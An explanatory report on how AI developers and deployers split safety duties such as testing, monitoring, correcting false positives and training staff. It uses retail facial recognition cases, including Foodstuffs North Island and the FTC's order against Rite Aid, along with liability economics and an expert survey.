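# Splitting safety duties between AI developers and the businesses that deploy them

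## What do AI developers and deployers each do, and which safety duties lie between them?

An AI developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or system. A deployer is an organisation, such as a supermarket, a police force or an employer, that uses one in its own work. The deployer usually buys or licenses the system from a vendor, which is often but not always the developer. EU law uses the word "provider" for the party that puts a system on the market under its own name, and it attaches extra duties to certain listed uses, which it calls "high-risk".

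Most deployers did not build the AI systems they use, so they and the developers have to divide the safety work. This work includes testing whether the system performs well enough, monitoring it in use, handling its mistakes and training the people who act on its output. Facial recognition is a useful example because a single purchase can involve all of these tasks, and because regulators and courts have already had to decide who was responsible for what.

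### One purchase, step by step

Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes such a purchase from start to finish. The company franchises more than 300 supermarkets in New Zealand, some of which use facial recognition to spot people who have assaulted staff, stolen high-value goods or done similar harm there.

The developer's work comes first, mostly out of the shop's sight. The developer trains an algorithm on a large collection of face images to turn a picture of a face into a string of numbers, called a template. Two pictures should give similar templates only if they show the same person. The developer chooses the training images, tests the result and may submit it to an outside laboratory. The supermarkets use Imagus, made by the Australian company Vix Vizion, which is both developer and vendor here. The US National Institute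 of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has long run face recognition tests, has evaluated Imagus. A purchase can also involve more suppliers. The separate Foodstuffs company in the South Island combined Vix Vizion's matching software with a platform from the New Zealand firm Auror, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*.

From then on the shop makes most of the decisions. It places the cameras, which determines the angle, lighting and distance. It also fills the watchlist, the set of face images that the system compares with everyone who comes in. In the Foodstuffs stores, staff take these images from CCTV footage after an incident. Two of them must agree that the person meets the criteria and that the picture is good enough. They may not add anyone under 18, and an offender's entry lasts two years at most.

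When a visitor walks in, the software finds the face in the video, computes a template and compares it with every template on the watchlist. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and staff receive an alert if a score reaches the match threshold. The stores have raised their threshold from 90% to 93%. Foodstuffs calls this an "accuracy level", which is misleading because the threshold is a cut-off on similarity, not the share of alerts that name the right person. *FRT Inquiry* (2025), a summary by New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, reports that during a 2024 trial in 25 stores, the system raised 1,742 alerts and staff confirmed 1,208 of them, or 69%.

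The last step is the instruction to staff, which requires two trained employees to agree that the faces match before anyone acts. If they agree, they respond, sometimes with help from security guards the store hires from another company. An alert that names the wrong person is a false positive.

### The four tasks

The safety work in this arrangement consists of testing, monitoring, handling false positives and training staff. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of failing at all four.

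Testing means measuring how often the system finds the people it should and how often it flags people it should not, before anyone relies on it. A laboratory test does this on a standard dataset. A field test does it under the conditions of real use, which takes much more work. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested software from the Japanese company NEC that two British police forces were using. Volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff among the public, wearing barcoded badges so that the researchers knew who had passed and when. Without known identities, the researchers could not have counted the people the software missed. They then replayed the video against a watchlist of the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 others.

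After launch, a deployer can monitor the system by recording every alert, noting whether it was right, and looking for a camera or watchlist picture that produces an unusual number of errors. The main limit on this monitoring is that the deployer cannot record the listed people whom the system missed. Records of the alerts can also be incomplete. In the Foodstuffs stores, the system emails the details of each alert to head office, which keeps them for three years, but the email leaves out the visitor's image, and the system deletes that image at midnight. A later audit therefore relies largely on what staff wrote down, unless the separate CCTV footage survives.

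The human check is the first step in handling false positives. If a mistake still reaches a customer, someone has to put things right with that person, find the cause and, if it is a poor watchlist entry, remove it. Foodstuffs North Island requires a quarterly review of watchlists for entries with bad images or too many false positives, and a set procedure for misidentifications.

Nobody at the Foodstuffs stores gets access to the system until they have completed training in how to compare two faces, how the system tends to go wrong and what to do on an alert. This training is just as important when the software is good. Staff at a Sainsbury's in south London ordered a customer, Warren Rajah, to leave after an alert about somebody else. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), Sainsbury's said that the technology was not at fault and that its staff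 had approached the wrong person. The vendor, Facewatch, gave the same explanation, which also cleared its product.

### How many alerts are right?

Suppose a shop has 20,000 visitors a day, 5 of whom are on its watchlist. The system detects 90% of those 5 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

- True alerts: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 a day
- False alerts: 19,995 × 0.001 ≈ 20 a day
- Share of alerts that are right: 4.5 ÷ 24.5 ≈ 18%

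Fewer than one in five alerts is correct, even though the system wrongly flags only one in a thousand unlisted visitors. Unlisted visitors outnumber listed ones by about 4,000 to 1, so even this small error rate produces many more false alerts than correct ones. A guard who treated each alert as proof would confront about twenty innocent people a day.

The 0.1% figure is realistic for older software. Mansfield gives it as the approximate rate for earlier versions of the NEC product, which also detected only about 72% of the people on the watchlist. Newer systems do much better. On 8 January 2026 the Metropolitan Police ran a deployment in Hammersmith, London, that was close to the example in size, with an estimated 20,955 faces and a watchlist of 16,844. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists eight alerts, none of them false. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition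 alerts'* reports that the force put its false alert rate at 0.0003% over more than three million faces. At that rate the shop would see a false alert roughly once every 17 days. These are the force's own counts, and a shop that fills its watchlist with CCTV stills is unlikely to match them.

A system with a low error rate can also produce mostly false alerts if few people on the watchlist walk past. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against facial recognition.

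The threshold is the easiest to change of the settings that affect the result. The table applies the rates Mansfield estimated for a watchlist of 10,000 to the same imaginary shop.

| Match threshold | Listed people detected | Others wrongly flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 4.7 | 13 | 27% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 4.4 | 5.4 | 45% |
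| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 60% |
| 0.64 | 79% | under 0.004% | 4.0 | under 0.8 | over 83% |

Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.64 makes the shop miss less than one more detection a day and gives it about twelve fewer false alerts. It also changes who is wrongly matched. At 0.56 the software wrongly matched 33 of the volunteers, and 22 of them were Black, although Black volunteers accounted for only 29% of the walks past the cameras. At 0.60 and above Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance, but there were few errors to compare. NEC sets the default threshold at 0.60, and the deployer can raise or lower it. The London police used 0.64 in Hammersmith.

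The length of the watchlist is the deployer's choice, but its effect depends on the developer's design. Most algorithms compare a visitor with each entry separately. If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match and the list has *N* entries, then, in the model in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, the chance of wrongly flagging a visitor is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or approximately *N* × *f* when *f* is very small.

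The example's 0.1% would fit a list of 1,000 people and an *f* of one in a million. If the shop added another 1,000 people who never visit, it would get 40 false alerts a day and still only 4.5 true ones, so about one alert in ten would be right. A significant minority of algorithms work differently, and with some of them the false positive rate stays level as the list grows. A shop cannot tell which kind it has bought unless the vendor discloses it or somebody tests it. Mansfield also assumed that errors rise in proportion to list size when he calculated his figures for shorter lists, which he scaled down from errors measured against 178,000 images.

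Control over image quality is more divided. The shop chooses the watchlist pictures and the cameras, while the vendor's software decides which faces are clear enough to compare. In Cardiff, extreme heat disabled the police cameras during Mansfield's study, and the police installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. Detection fell markedly because the faces in the new footage were smaller and turned further from the camera. Looser face detection settings restored it. Similar loosening on the London footage raised detection at the 0.60 threshold from 85% to 89%, but also let in poorer images and produced more false positives. Detection was also lower in crowds, which neither party controls directly. It was 91% when up to 70 people a minute walked towards the camera and 85% when more did.

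### What each party can see

The developer knows how it trained the system, which images it used and where the system failed in tests, but not how a particular shop has hung its cameras, whom the shop has put on its watchlist or whether the guards really check matches. The shop knows these things, or can find them out, but cannot look inside the algorithm. In New Zealand's supermarket trial, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner noted that the technology came from overseas and lacked training data for the New Zealand population, so nobody could be fully confident that it treated Māori and Pacific people fairly. The supermarkets could not fix this, but they could check every match by eye, and the regulator insisted that they do so.

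Privacy rules can widen the gap. Under the Foodstuffs arrangement, Vix Vizion may see personal data only for support and maintenance, and nobody may use the data to train the algorithm. This is a sensible protection for shoppers, but it also prevents the developer from using the faces its product mixed up in those stores to improve it.

Research on other uses of AI describes much the same split. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, found it in hiring software, where vendors design the algorithms with little view of how employers use them, and employers choose and configure tools that they cannot inspect. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, likewise conclude that no single actor has a complete picture. (They call the business that puts the system to work the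 "user" and keep "deployer" for firms that adapt it along the way.)

Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single actor could audit the whole system even if all the parties cooperated. That may be true of hiring systems assembled from several vendors' parts, but it seems too strong for face recognition, since Mansfield tested a vendor's algorithm on the deployers' own cameras, streets and settings. But his study left out the officers who judge the alerts, and in a shop their judgement decides whether a false positive becomes an accusation.

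A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single fixed use, and it lengthens the supply chain. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that developers of task-specific systems often work with their customers and know the intended use. A general-purpose model may instead pass through a downstream developer, a company that adapts the model or builds a product on it, before reaching a deployer. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started with 36 large model developers and used public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations.

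## On what grounds can a duty be placed on one party rather than the other?

To decide whether a safety duty should fall on the developer or the deployer, lawyers usually ask who controlled the risk, who could foresee it, who gained from it and who could have acted on it. Economists ask who could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. These questions often lead to the same party, but when they don't, the choice between them determines who does the work and who pays.

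### Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) finds four principles behind the Act's division of duties. The most familiar is control, which holds that the more control a party has over how a system is built or runs, the more it should answer for. Product safety law puts the main duties on manufacturers because they control the design. Similarly, an AI developer chooses the training data and built-in safeguards, while the deployer decides who uses the system, for which tasks, and whether a person checks the output. Under this principle, a face recognition vendor would answer for how its software compares faces, and a shop using it would answer for its own cameras and watchlist.

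A party can often choose how much control to keep, so a rule that ties duties to control rewards it for keeping little. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and can no longer stop anyone from misusing the model. The EU Act relaxes some duties for these developers. Teichmann explains that some obligations are impractical for a developer to meet once it has released the model. But the developer has full control when it decides to publish, so it could have a duty to test the model first.

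Foreseeability matters because a party cannot guard against a harm it cannot anticipate. The developer of a language model can foresee that people may use it to write disinformation or malware. A hospital is better placed than the developer to foresee that its doctors will rely too heavily on a diagnostic tool, and an employer is better placed to foresee that a hiring tool may discriminate against applicants. Teichmann concludes that each party should assess the risks it can see at its own stage, the developer before release and the deployer during use.

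Foreseeability works better for ruling a party out than for choosing between two. Once a kind of mistake is well known, everyone in the supply chain can foresee it. Face recognition vendors and the shops that use their systems both know that guards sometimes act on a wrong match. The developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, may have little idea how people will use it. A foreseeability test also gives companies a reason to test less, since they would then foresee fewer problems. Courts usually deal with this by asking what a reasonable company in the same position would have foreseen.

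The benefit principle resembles the polluter-pays rule. Teichmann argues that if automated credit scoring saves a bank money, the bank should spend part of the saving on training and monitoring. If the law put every duty on the provider, the bank could use the system recklessly and defend itself by saying the provider had certified it.

Benefit is a fair guide to who should pay for harm but a poor guide to who should prevent it, because the party that profits most may have no means of stopping a particular mistake. Giving that party a duty to stop it would then cost money without making anyone safer. It is also hard to keep the cost on the party the law assigns it to. A vendor that has to pay for errors can raise its licence fee, and the shop can then raise its prices, leaving shoppers to pay part of the cost, including those the system misidentified.

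Capability covers expertise, money and technical access. If a language model sometimes reveals personal data from its training set, the developer can retrain it or add a filter far more easily than a company that only rents access to the model. But a hospital can validate a diagnostic tool on its own patients, which the developer cannot do for every hospital. Teichmann would also ask less of small companies. A small company that adapts an open model for a niche use might only have to document the model's limits and test that use, leaving the harder fixes to the original developer.

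The allowance for small companies is questionable, because a false accusation does a shopper as much harm in a corner shop as in a supermarket. A shop that cannot run a field test could pay someone else to do it, share the cost with other shops or manage without the system. If the law excuses the shop from testing, it has less reason to do any of these.

Teichmann believes that, under the four principles together, no party is given tasks it cannot carry out and none can avoid responsibility by blaming another. That seems too optimistic, because the principles can conflict. The shop controls the match threshold, for example, but the vendor is usually better able to say how many errors each setting produces. Both can foresee false positives, and both benefit from the system. For doubtful cases, Teichmann suggests asking which party has both control and capability, but here neither has both.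 The obvious solution is to give the vendor a duty to disclose the error rates and the shop a duty to consider them when choosing a setting.

### The party that can avoid the loss most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, gave the economists' answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should mainly try to keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible. A loss should therefore fall on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". That party will compare the cost of a precaution with the cost of the accidents it would otherwise have to pay for, and will take the precaution if it costs less. The court only has to identify the party best placed to make this comparison, rather than work out the right level of care itself.

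Taken literally, the rule can give results that seem unfair. The cheapest way to avoid a false match might be for the shopper to go to another shop, but few people would say that the shopper should therefore bear the loss. Calabresi accepted that justice limits how far the law may go to keep costs low. The rule is also hard to apply, because courts rarely know what each side's precautions would have cost, especially when one precaution is a change to software that only the developer understands.

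The rule also works best when only one party should take care, but in many accidents more than one should. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed accidents that both the injurer and the victim can prevent in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If the injurer always pays for the accident, the victim has no financial reason to be careful. If the injurer pays only when careless, both have a reason. The injurer takes care to avoid liability, and the victim takes care because the loss will then fall on the victim. A developer and a deployer are two possible injurers, and the victim is usually somebody else, but a similar problem arises between developer and deployer.

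### An example with two precautions

Suppose a system will cause expected harm of 100 in a year if nobody takes precautions. The developer can test it more thoroughly, which costs 10 and removes 30 of the harm. The deployer can check alerts more carefully, which costs 10 and removes 50. The two precautions catch different mistakes, so together they remove 80.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Harm left | Total cost |
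|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Developer only | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Deployer only | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the deployer alone is liable for the harm, it will spend 10 to save 50. The developer has no reason to spend anything on avoiding accidents, so the total stays at 60. If the developer alone is liable, it spends 10 to save 30, the deployer does nothing, and the total is 80. A court that had to choose one least-cost avoider should therefore choose the deployer, but the developer would then skip testing that would remove three times as much harm as it costs.

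The result depends on how much the two precautions overlap. If thorough testing removed 30% of the harm and careful checking removed half of the rest, the remaining harm would be 35 and the total would be 55. Care by both would still be worthwhile, though only just. If the deployer's checks caught every mistake that the developer's testing would have prevented, the testing would add nothing and the total with care by both would be 70. The whole duty should then fall on the deployer. The case for a second duty depends on how much harm the second precaution prevents beyond the first, which is often the hardest figure to obtain.

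### When a contract can repair the gap

The two companies may be able to solve the problem themselves. If the deployer is liable, the developer's testing would save it 30 and cost the developer 10, so both gain from a deal at any price between 10 and 30. At a price of 20, the deployer bears 10 for its own checks, 20 for the developer's testing and 20 for the remaining harm, a total of 50 compared with 60 before. The developer makes a profit of 10. If the developer were liable instead, it could pay the deployer between 10 and 50 to check alerts. Either way, the companies' combined cost falls to 40. This applies Ronald Coase's argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the cheapest arrangement no matter which of them the law first makes liable.

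However, bargaining costs something. In the example, the deal is worth 20 to the two companies together, so they will not make it if negotiating it and checking that the developer complies cost more than that. A large supermarket group can spread these costs over hundreds of stores, but a single shop will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Good information matters just as much, because the shop may find it difficult to tell whether the developer has done the extra testing. If the shop thinks there is only a one in four chance that the developer will do it, the promise is worth 7.5 to the shop, less than the 10 the testing costs. A deal would make sense only if the shop put the chance above one in three.

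The party that is liable must also be able to pay. Suppose the expected harm of 100 comes from a 10% chance of an accident that does 1,000 of damage. The deployer's care lowers that chance by five percentage points and the developer's by three. A liable deployer with assets of only 150 cannot lose more than that, so its own care is worth 7.5 to it and the developer's 4.5. Each party's care costs 10, so the deployer will neither take care itself nor pay the developer to, and the victims will bear most of the loss. Compulsory insurance might help if the insurer can see how careful the company is and sets the premium accordingly.

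Something similar happens if victims don't claim compensation. A wrongly accused shopper may not know that a face recognition system was involved, or may not think a lawsuit is worth the trouble. If only one victim in ten obtained compensation, the deployer's checks would save it 5 instead of 50, and it would have no financial reason to carry them out. The shopper is not a party to the contract between the shop and the vendor, so neither company has to consider the shopper's uncompensated harm when negotiating it. Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that safety regulation has the advantage over lawsuits where those responsible could not pay for the harm or would escape being sued. A disclaimer or an indemnity in the contract may also shift the cost of compensation from one company to the other without leading either to take more precautions.

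### Overlapping duties

The law can instead require both parties to take care. If each must take its own precaution or pay for the harm its failure adds, the developer will spend 10 to avoid paying 30, and the deployer will spend 10 to avoid paying 50. The total comes to 40 without any bargaining. But a regulator or court then has to decide what care each side owes, and it may know less about the costs than either company does.

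Another argument for overlapping duties is that precautions fail. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) call this "defense in depth", where several parties each maintain their own safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. But they also warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many parties share a responsibility that nobody really holds it.

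Suppose the parties in the example split the bill for any harm. The developer's testing saves it money only if it bears more than a third of the bill, and the deployer's checks save it money only if it bears more than a fifth. With an even split, both take care. If an installer and a security contractor who cannot prevent the harm also take equal shares, the developer's testing saves it only 7.5, which is less than it costs, so the developer stops testing while the deployer carries on. If six parties share the bill equally, the deployer's checks save it only about 8.3 and it stops as well, so nobody is working to prevent the harm even though all six are liable for it.

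Reliance on others can have the same effect even when the penalties are large. Guards who believe that the vendor has tested the software thoroughly may look less closely at each match, and a vendor who expects the guards to look closely may test less. The two safeguards are then much less independent than they appear. Both problems are reasons to give each party a definite task rather than give all the work to one party, and to set penalties for neglect that do not shrink as other parties join the chain.

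### What 272 experts said about responsibility

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts who should deal with the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the group's anonymous answers in between. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to weapons. Experts rated only the risks on which they said they had relevant knowledge, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

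For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of actor on a five-point scale from "not at all responsible" to "primarily responsible". The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). This definition comes close to two of Teichmann's principles, control and capability, but includes neither benefit nor the cost of prevention.

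Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies on most of them. The experts rated deployers moderately to highly responsible on many risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that those best placed to reduce the risks are not those most likely to suffer from them. The shopper in the example likewise bears losses that do not appear in either company's accounts.

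Saeri and colleagues conclude that general-purpose developers and governments should keep primary responsibility, and that other parties should add layers of protection without taking it over. This is partly because a deployer's precautions may come too late or cover too few users to matter if a model can help someone build a weapon.

Some experts disagreed, and their written comments are more useful than the medians for dividing duties. One, who had worked on the deployer's side, considered deployers primarily responsible for privacy because they choose the suppliers, decide what data to send and how long to keep it, and deal directly with the people concerned. Another thought it wrong to blame model developers for security weaknesses that arise in the system around the model. A third pointed out that companies that license a model can ignore even effective safeguards against overreliance,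 and often have an incentive to do so. All three assigned responsibility according to who had control, and they differed from the majority because they had a particular risk in mind.

A survey can show what informed people expect of each party and whether they still disagree after reading one another's reasons. The researchers did not ask which precautions work or what they cost, and a survey could not establish either. They accept that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, which more data will not settle. The panel was also not a cross-section of the industry. Among those who gave their type of employer, about 69% worked at universities or other research organisations and 4% at frontier AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. As a bank, it is more likely to deploy AI systems than to sell them, though the researchers state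 that it had no influence on the data or the analysis.

The ratings are also hard to turn into a division of work. The experts scored each actor separately, so they could call both the developer and the regulator "primarily responsible" for the same risk. The definition of a deployer covered both a shop that uses a finished system and a company that builds a public product on somebody else's model. Face recognition vendors would count as developers of specialised AI, a separate category in the survey, so the main result about general-purpose developers does not apply to them.

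## What did the Rite Aid case require of a retailer that bought its system?

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its US stores from 2012 to 2020, with systems it had bought from two vendors. In December 2023 the FTC sued Rite Aid over how it had used them and filed a proposed settlement the same day. The FTC did not charge either vendor. The resulting order sets out in unusual detail what a retailer must do before it relies on a system someone else built.

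### How Rite Aid used the systems

The arrangement the FTC (2023) described in its complaint resembled the one in the New Zealand supermarkets, but its rules were much looser. The vendors operated and supported the software at Rite Aid's direction. Rite Aid decided whom to put on the watchlist and how staff should respond to alerts, and it chose the match threshold in consultation with the vendors. Store staff generally did not see the similarity score, so they could not tell a strong match from one that barely crossed the threshold.

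Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures came from CCTV or staff phones, and a few were photographs of driving licences or video screens. Rite Aid generally kept the pictures indefinitely. Most entries carried an instruction for staff to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and ordered staff not to reveal it to them or the media.

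In one five-day period, a single watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Los Angeles and Seattle. That is about 180 alerts a day for one person, and staff asked several customers to leave because of them. A store in the Bronx added another picture on 16 May 2020, and by July the picture had set off over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. This entry produced nearly 5% of all alerts in that period, which implies a total of more than 20,000.

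The FTC could not give an overall error rate because Rite Aid had never measured one, so the agency relied heavily on geography. The system raised over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the database, but this is weaker evidence of error than it looks, because shoplifters can travel. More than 2,000 alerts identified the same person in distant cities within an implausibly short time. At least one alert in each such group must have been wrong, though not necessarily all of them. Rite Aid's own employees provided better evidence by marking thousands of alerts as false between December 2019 and July 2020.

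### Failures at each of the four tasks

Rite Aid did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy. It began with a pilot in a few stores, which could have served as a field test, but it did not measure the rate of false alerts before expanding. When it switched to the second vendor, it knew, or should have known, that false alerts were common, and the FTC alleged that it again neither sought nor received test results. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

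Rite Aid's monitoring was little better. The first system had no way to record whether an alert was right, and Rite Aid set up no other procedure for doing so. The second let staff mark an alert as a "Bad Match" or note what they had done about it. Company policy required them to do so every time, but from December 2019 to July 2020 they recorded nothing for about two thirds of alerts. With so many outcomes missing, it is almost impossible to estimate an error rate. Suppose a system raises 900 alerts and staff record the outcome of 300, half of them false. The share of all alerts that were false could be anywhere from 17%, if every unrecorded alert was right, to 83%, if every one was wrong.

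Even these patchy records were enough to identify the worst watchlist entries. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the alerts from the Bronx picture, but they marked all of those as bad matches. Rite Aid still kept the entry active. A Rite Aid executive told the vendor that one picture, uploaded earlier that day, had already caused "dozens of false alerts". That entry came with an instruction to contact the police.

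Many of these errors came from poor images. Rite Aid had sensible image standards, including even lighting, a neutral expression and no glasses, but it regularly ignored them. One employee told the vendor that most of the images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate. The cameras did not adjust to changes in daylight, and many of the incidents happened at night, when image quality was worst.

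Staff were supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but Rite Aid gave them little help. Its policy called for one to two hours of training, but it almost never checked that employees had received it. The materials mostly explained how to use the app and add pictures, and at best mentioned false positives in passing. Rite Aid did not teach staff how to compare two faces. Their main check was to call out the name on the watchlist entry, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. In one store, staff called the police and asked a Black woman to leave after an alert for a picture that they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". In another case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

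Staff also went further than their instructions. When they received an alert with instructions to observe a customer or offer customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded observing them. A more accurate algorithm would have led to fewer of these confrontations, but it would not have stopped employees from asking people to leave when their instructions were only to watch them.

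### Why the vendor's disclaimer did not help

In its contract, the first vendor made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of its face recognition and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. Some of its alerts also carried a notice that put the entire risk on the user. In its alerts, the second vendor described a "PROBABLE match" and advised discretion.

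These terms protected the vendors against claims from Rite Aid, but they could not protect Rite Aid against a claim about its treatment of shoppers, who had not agreed to them. If anything, they made Rite Aid's position worse. The FTC quoted the first disclaimer as part of its case that Rite Aid had no evidence of accuracy, and a retailer has an obvious reason to test a product its supplier refuses to vouch for. If the vendor had promised accuracy, Rite Aid would have had a better answer on testing, but still no answer on the blurry pictures, the untrained staff or the entries it kept after repeated errors.

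The legal test made it hard for Rite Aid to defend itself by saying that somebody else had built the system. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair business practices. To count as unfair, a practice must do consumers substantial injury, or be likely to, and they must have no reasonable way of avoiding it. Any benefits to consumers or competition must also not outweigh the injury. The FTC described the injury at length, from public accusations and searches to customers who had to leave without their medicines. It did not argue the other two parts in any detail, although customers could hardly avoid a system that Rite Aid was hiding from them.

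The complaint addresses benefits in a one-sentence assertion, with no estimate of how much theft the system prevented, and a court might have wanted more. But the FTC objected to using face recognition without reasonable precautions, so the relevant benefits are those Rite Aid would have lost by taking those precautions. Asking for test results would have cost almost nothing. Removing the Bronx picture would have spared Los Angeles stores about a thousand alerts, though it might have meant missing one suspect in New York.

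The second charge also concerned suppliers. Since 2010 Rite Aid had been under an FTC order on data security, which required it to choose service providers that could protect personal information and to require them by contract to do so. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid often vetted them by telephone and did not keep the paperwork. Its written policy did require new vendors to answer questions about security and hand over any security assessments. Rite Aid could have questioned a supplier about accuracy in the same way, but it did not.

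### What the order requires

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* (2024), a federal judge entered the settlement terms on 26 February 2024, and on 5 March the FTC replaced its 2010 order with a new one that runs for 20 years.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years. The ban also covers use through an intermediary, so Rite Aid cannot have a security contractor run the system instead. The order requires Rite Aid to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms derived from them, and to instruct other companies that had received them to do the same. It imposes no fine and gives the shoppers no compensation.

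The safety rules cover any automated security system that uses people's faces, voices, movements or other bodily traits. They would apply to face recognition once the ban ended.

| Task | Main requirement | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Written review of possible harms, test results, training data, equipment and store locations | Before use, then every 12 months |
| Testing | Measure error rates under conditions that closely match real use, and compare demographic groups | Before use, then every 12 months |
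| Monitoring | Record whether each output was wrong and what staff did about it | Every output |
| Correcting the watchlist | Remove pictures linked to two or more errors | At least monthly |
| Answering complaints | Confirm receipt, then investigate and reply in writing | Within 7 days, then within a further 30 |
| Training | Teach staff to judge outputs and image quality, and to know the system's limits and their own biases | At least yearly |

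The testing rule requires a test that reflects the shop's own cameras and the part its staff play, so a good laboratory score would not satisfy it. Mansfield's study of the British police systems would have covered only part of what the rule requires, because it left out the officers who judged the alerts. The test must also count the people on the watchlist whom the system misses, which ordinary monitoring cannot do. Rite Aid may test only on volunteers who have expressly consented.

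Error rates are hard to compare between demographic groups when false alerts are rare. If a system wrongly flags 0.1% of visitors, a test with 1,000 volunteers from each of two groups should produce about one false alert per group, which is far too few to compare. With 10,000 volunteers per group, it would produce about ten each, enough to reveal a large difference but not a moderate one. The FTC required Rite Aid to measure any "statistically significant variation" but set no minimum test size, and a small test will rarely detect such variation. A shop could get more errors from the same volunteers by replaying the footage against a much larger watchlist, as Mansfield did.

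The rule on watchlist pictures is simpler and probably more useful, since it requires removing a picture after two recorded errors. Under that rule, the Bronx picture should have come off the list at the first monthly review, even though staff recorded so few outcomes. The yearly training must cover automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. This bias may explain why the employees acted on the alert even though the picture in front of them showed a blonde white woman.

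The yearly assessment has to cover where the developer got its training data and how well that data represents the people who visit the stores. A retailer has no way of finding this out for itself, so the order requires Rite Aid to sign contracts that oblige its vendors to provide everything the assessment needs. If a vendor refused, Rite Aid could not lawfully use the product. The FTC was in effect regulating vendors through their customer, which works only if the customer has enough bargaining power to get those terms.

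Rite Aid must also stop using a system, or not start, if the company lacks "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the outputs are "likely to be accurate". The order does not put a number on this. If "likely" means that an alert must be right more often than wrong, the imaginary shop where only 18% of alerts were right would have to switch its system off, while the New Zealand supermarkets, with 69% of alerts confirmed, could keep theirs. If it means that the software must be right about most of the people it scans, almost any product would pass. The FTC defined an output as, among other things, a "match" or an "alert", which favours the stricter reading.

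Even if the software is accurate, Rite Aid must also stop using it if the company has reason to believe that errors could cause people substantial injury, discrimination or severe distress and cannot promptly remove the risk.

A wrongly accused shopper may never learn that face recognition was involved, so the order also requires Rite Aid to put up signs and give written notice to people it adds to the watchlist, and to anyone it takes potentially harmful action against because of an alert, with exceptions for safety. If someone complains, Rite Aid must tell them whether the alert was wrong and how it knows.

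### How far the case reaches

Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It said in a statement that it "fundamentally" disagreed with them, that the technology was a pilot in a limited number of stores, and that it had stopped using it before the FTC's investigation began. The FTC alleged that the company stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. These accounts of why and when it stopped may both be true. However, "pilot" understates a programme that lasted eight years, and the FTC described a pilot in a few stores followed by a wider rollout.

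The judge entered terms both sides had agreed to, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were true or whether they amounted to an unfair practice. Rite Aid also had little reason to fight. It had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, and a ban on technology it had abandoned in 2020 hardly affected it. The terms are therefore good evidence of what the FTC thought a careful retailer should do, but weaker evidence of what a court would have ordered if a solvent company had fought the case.

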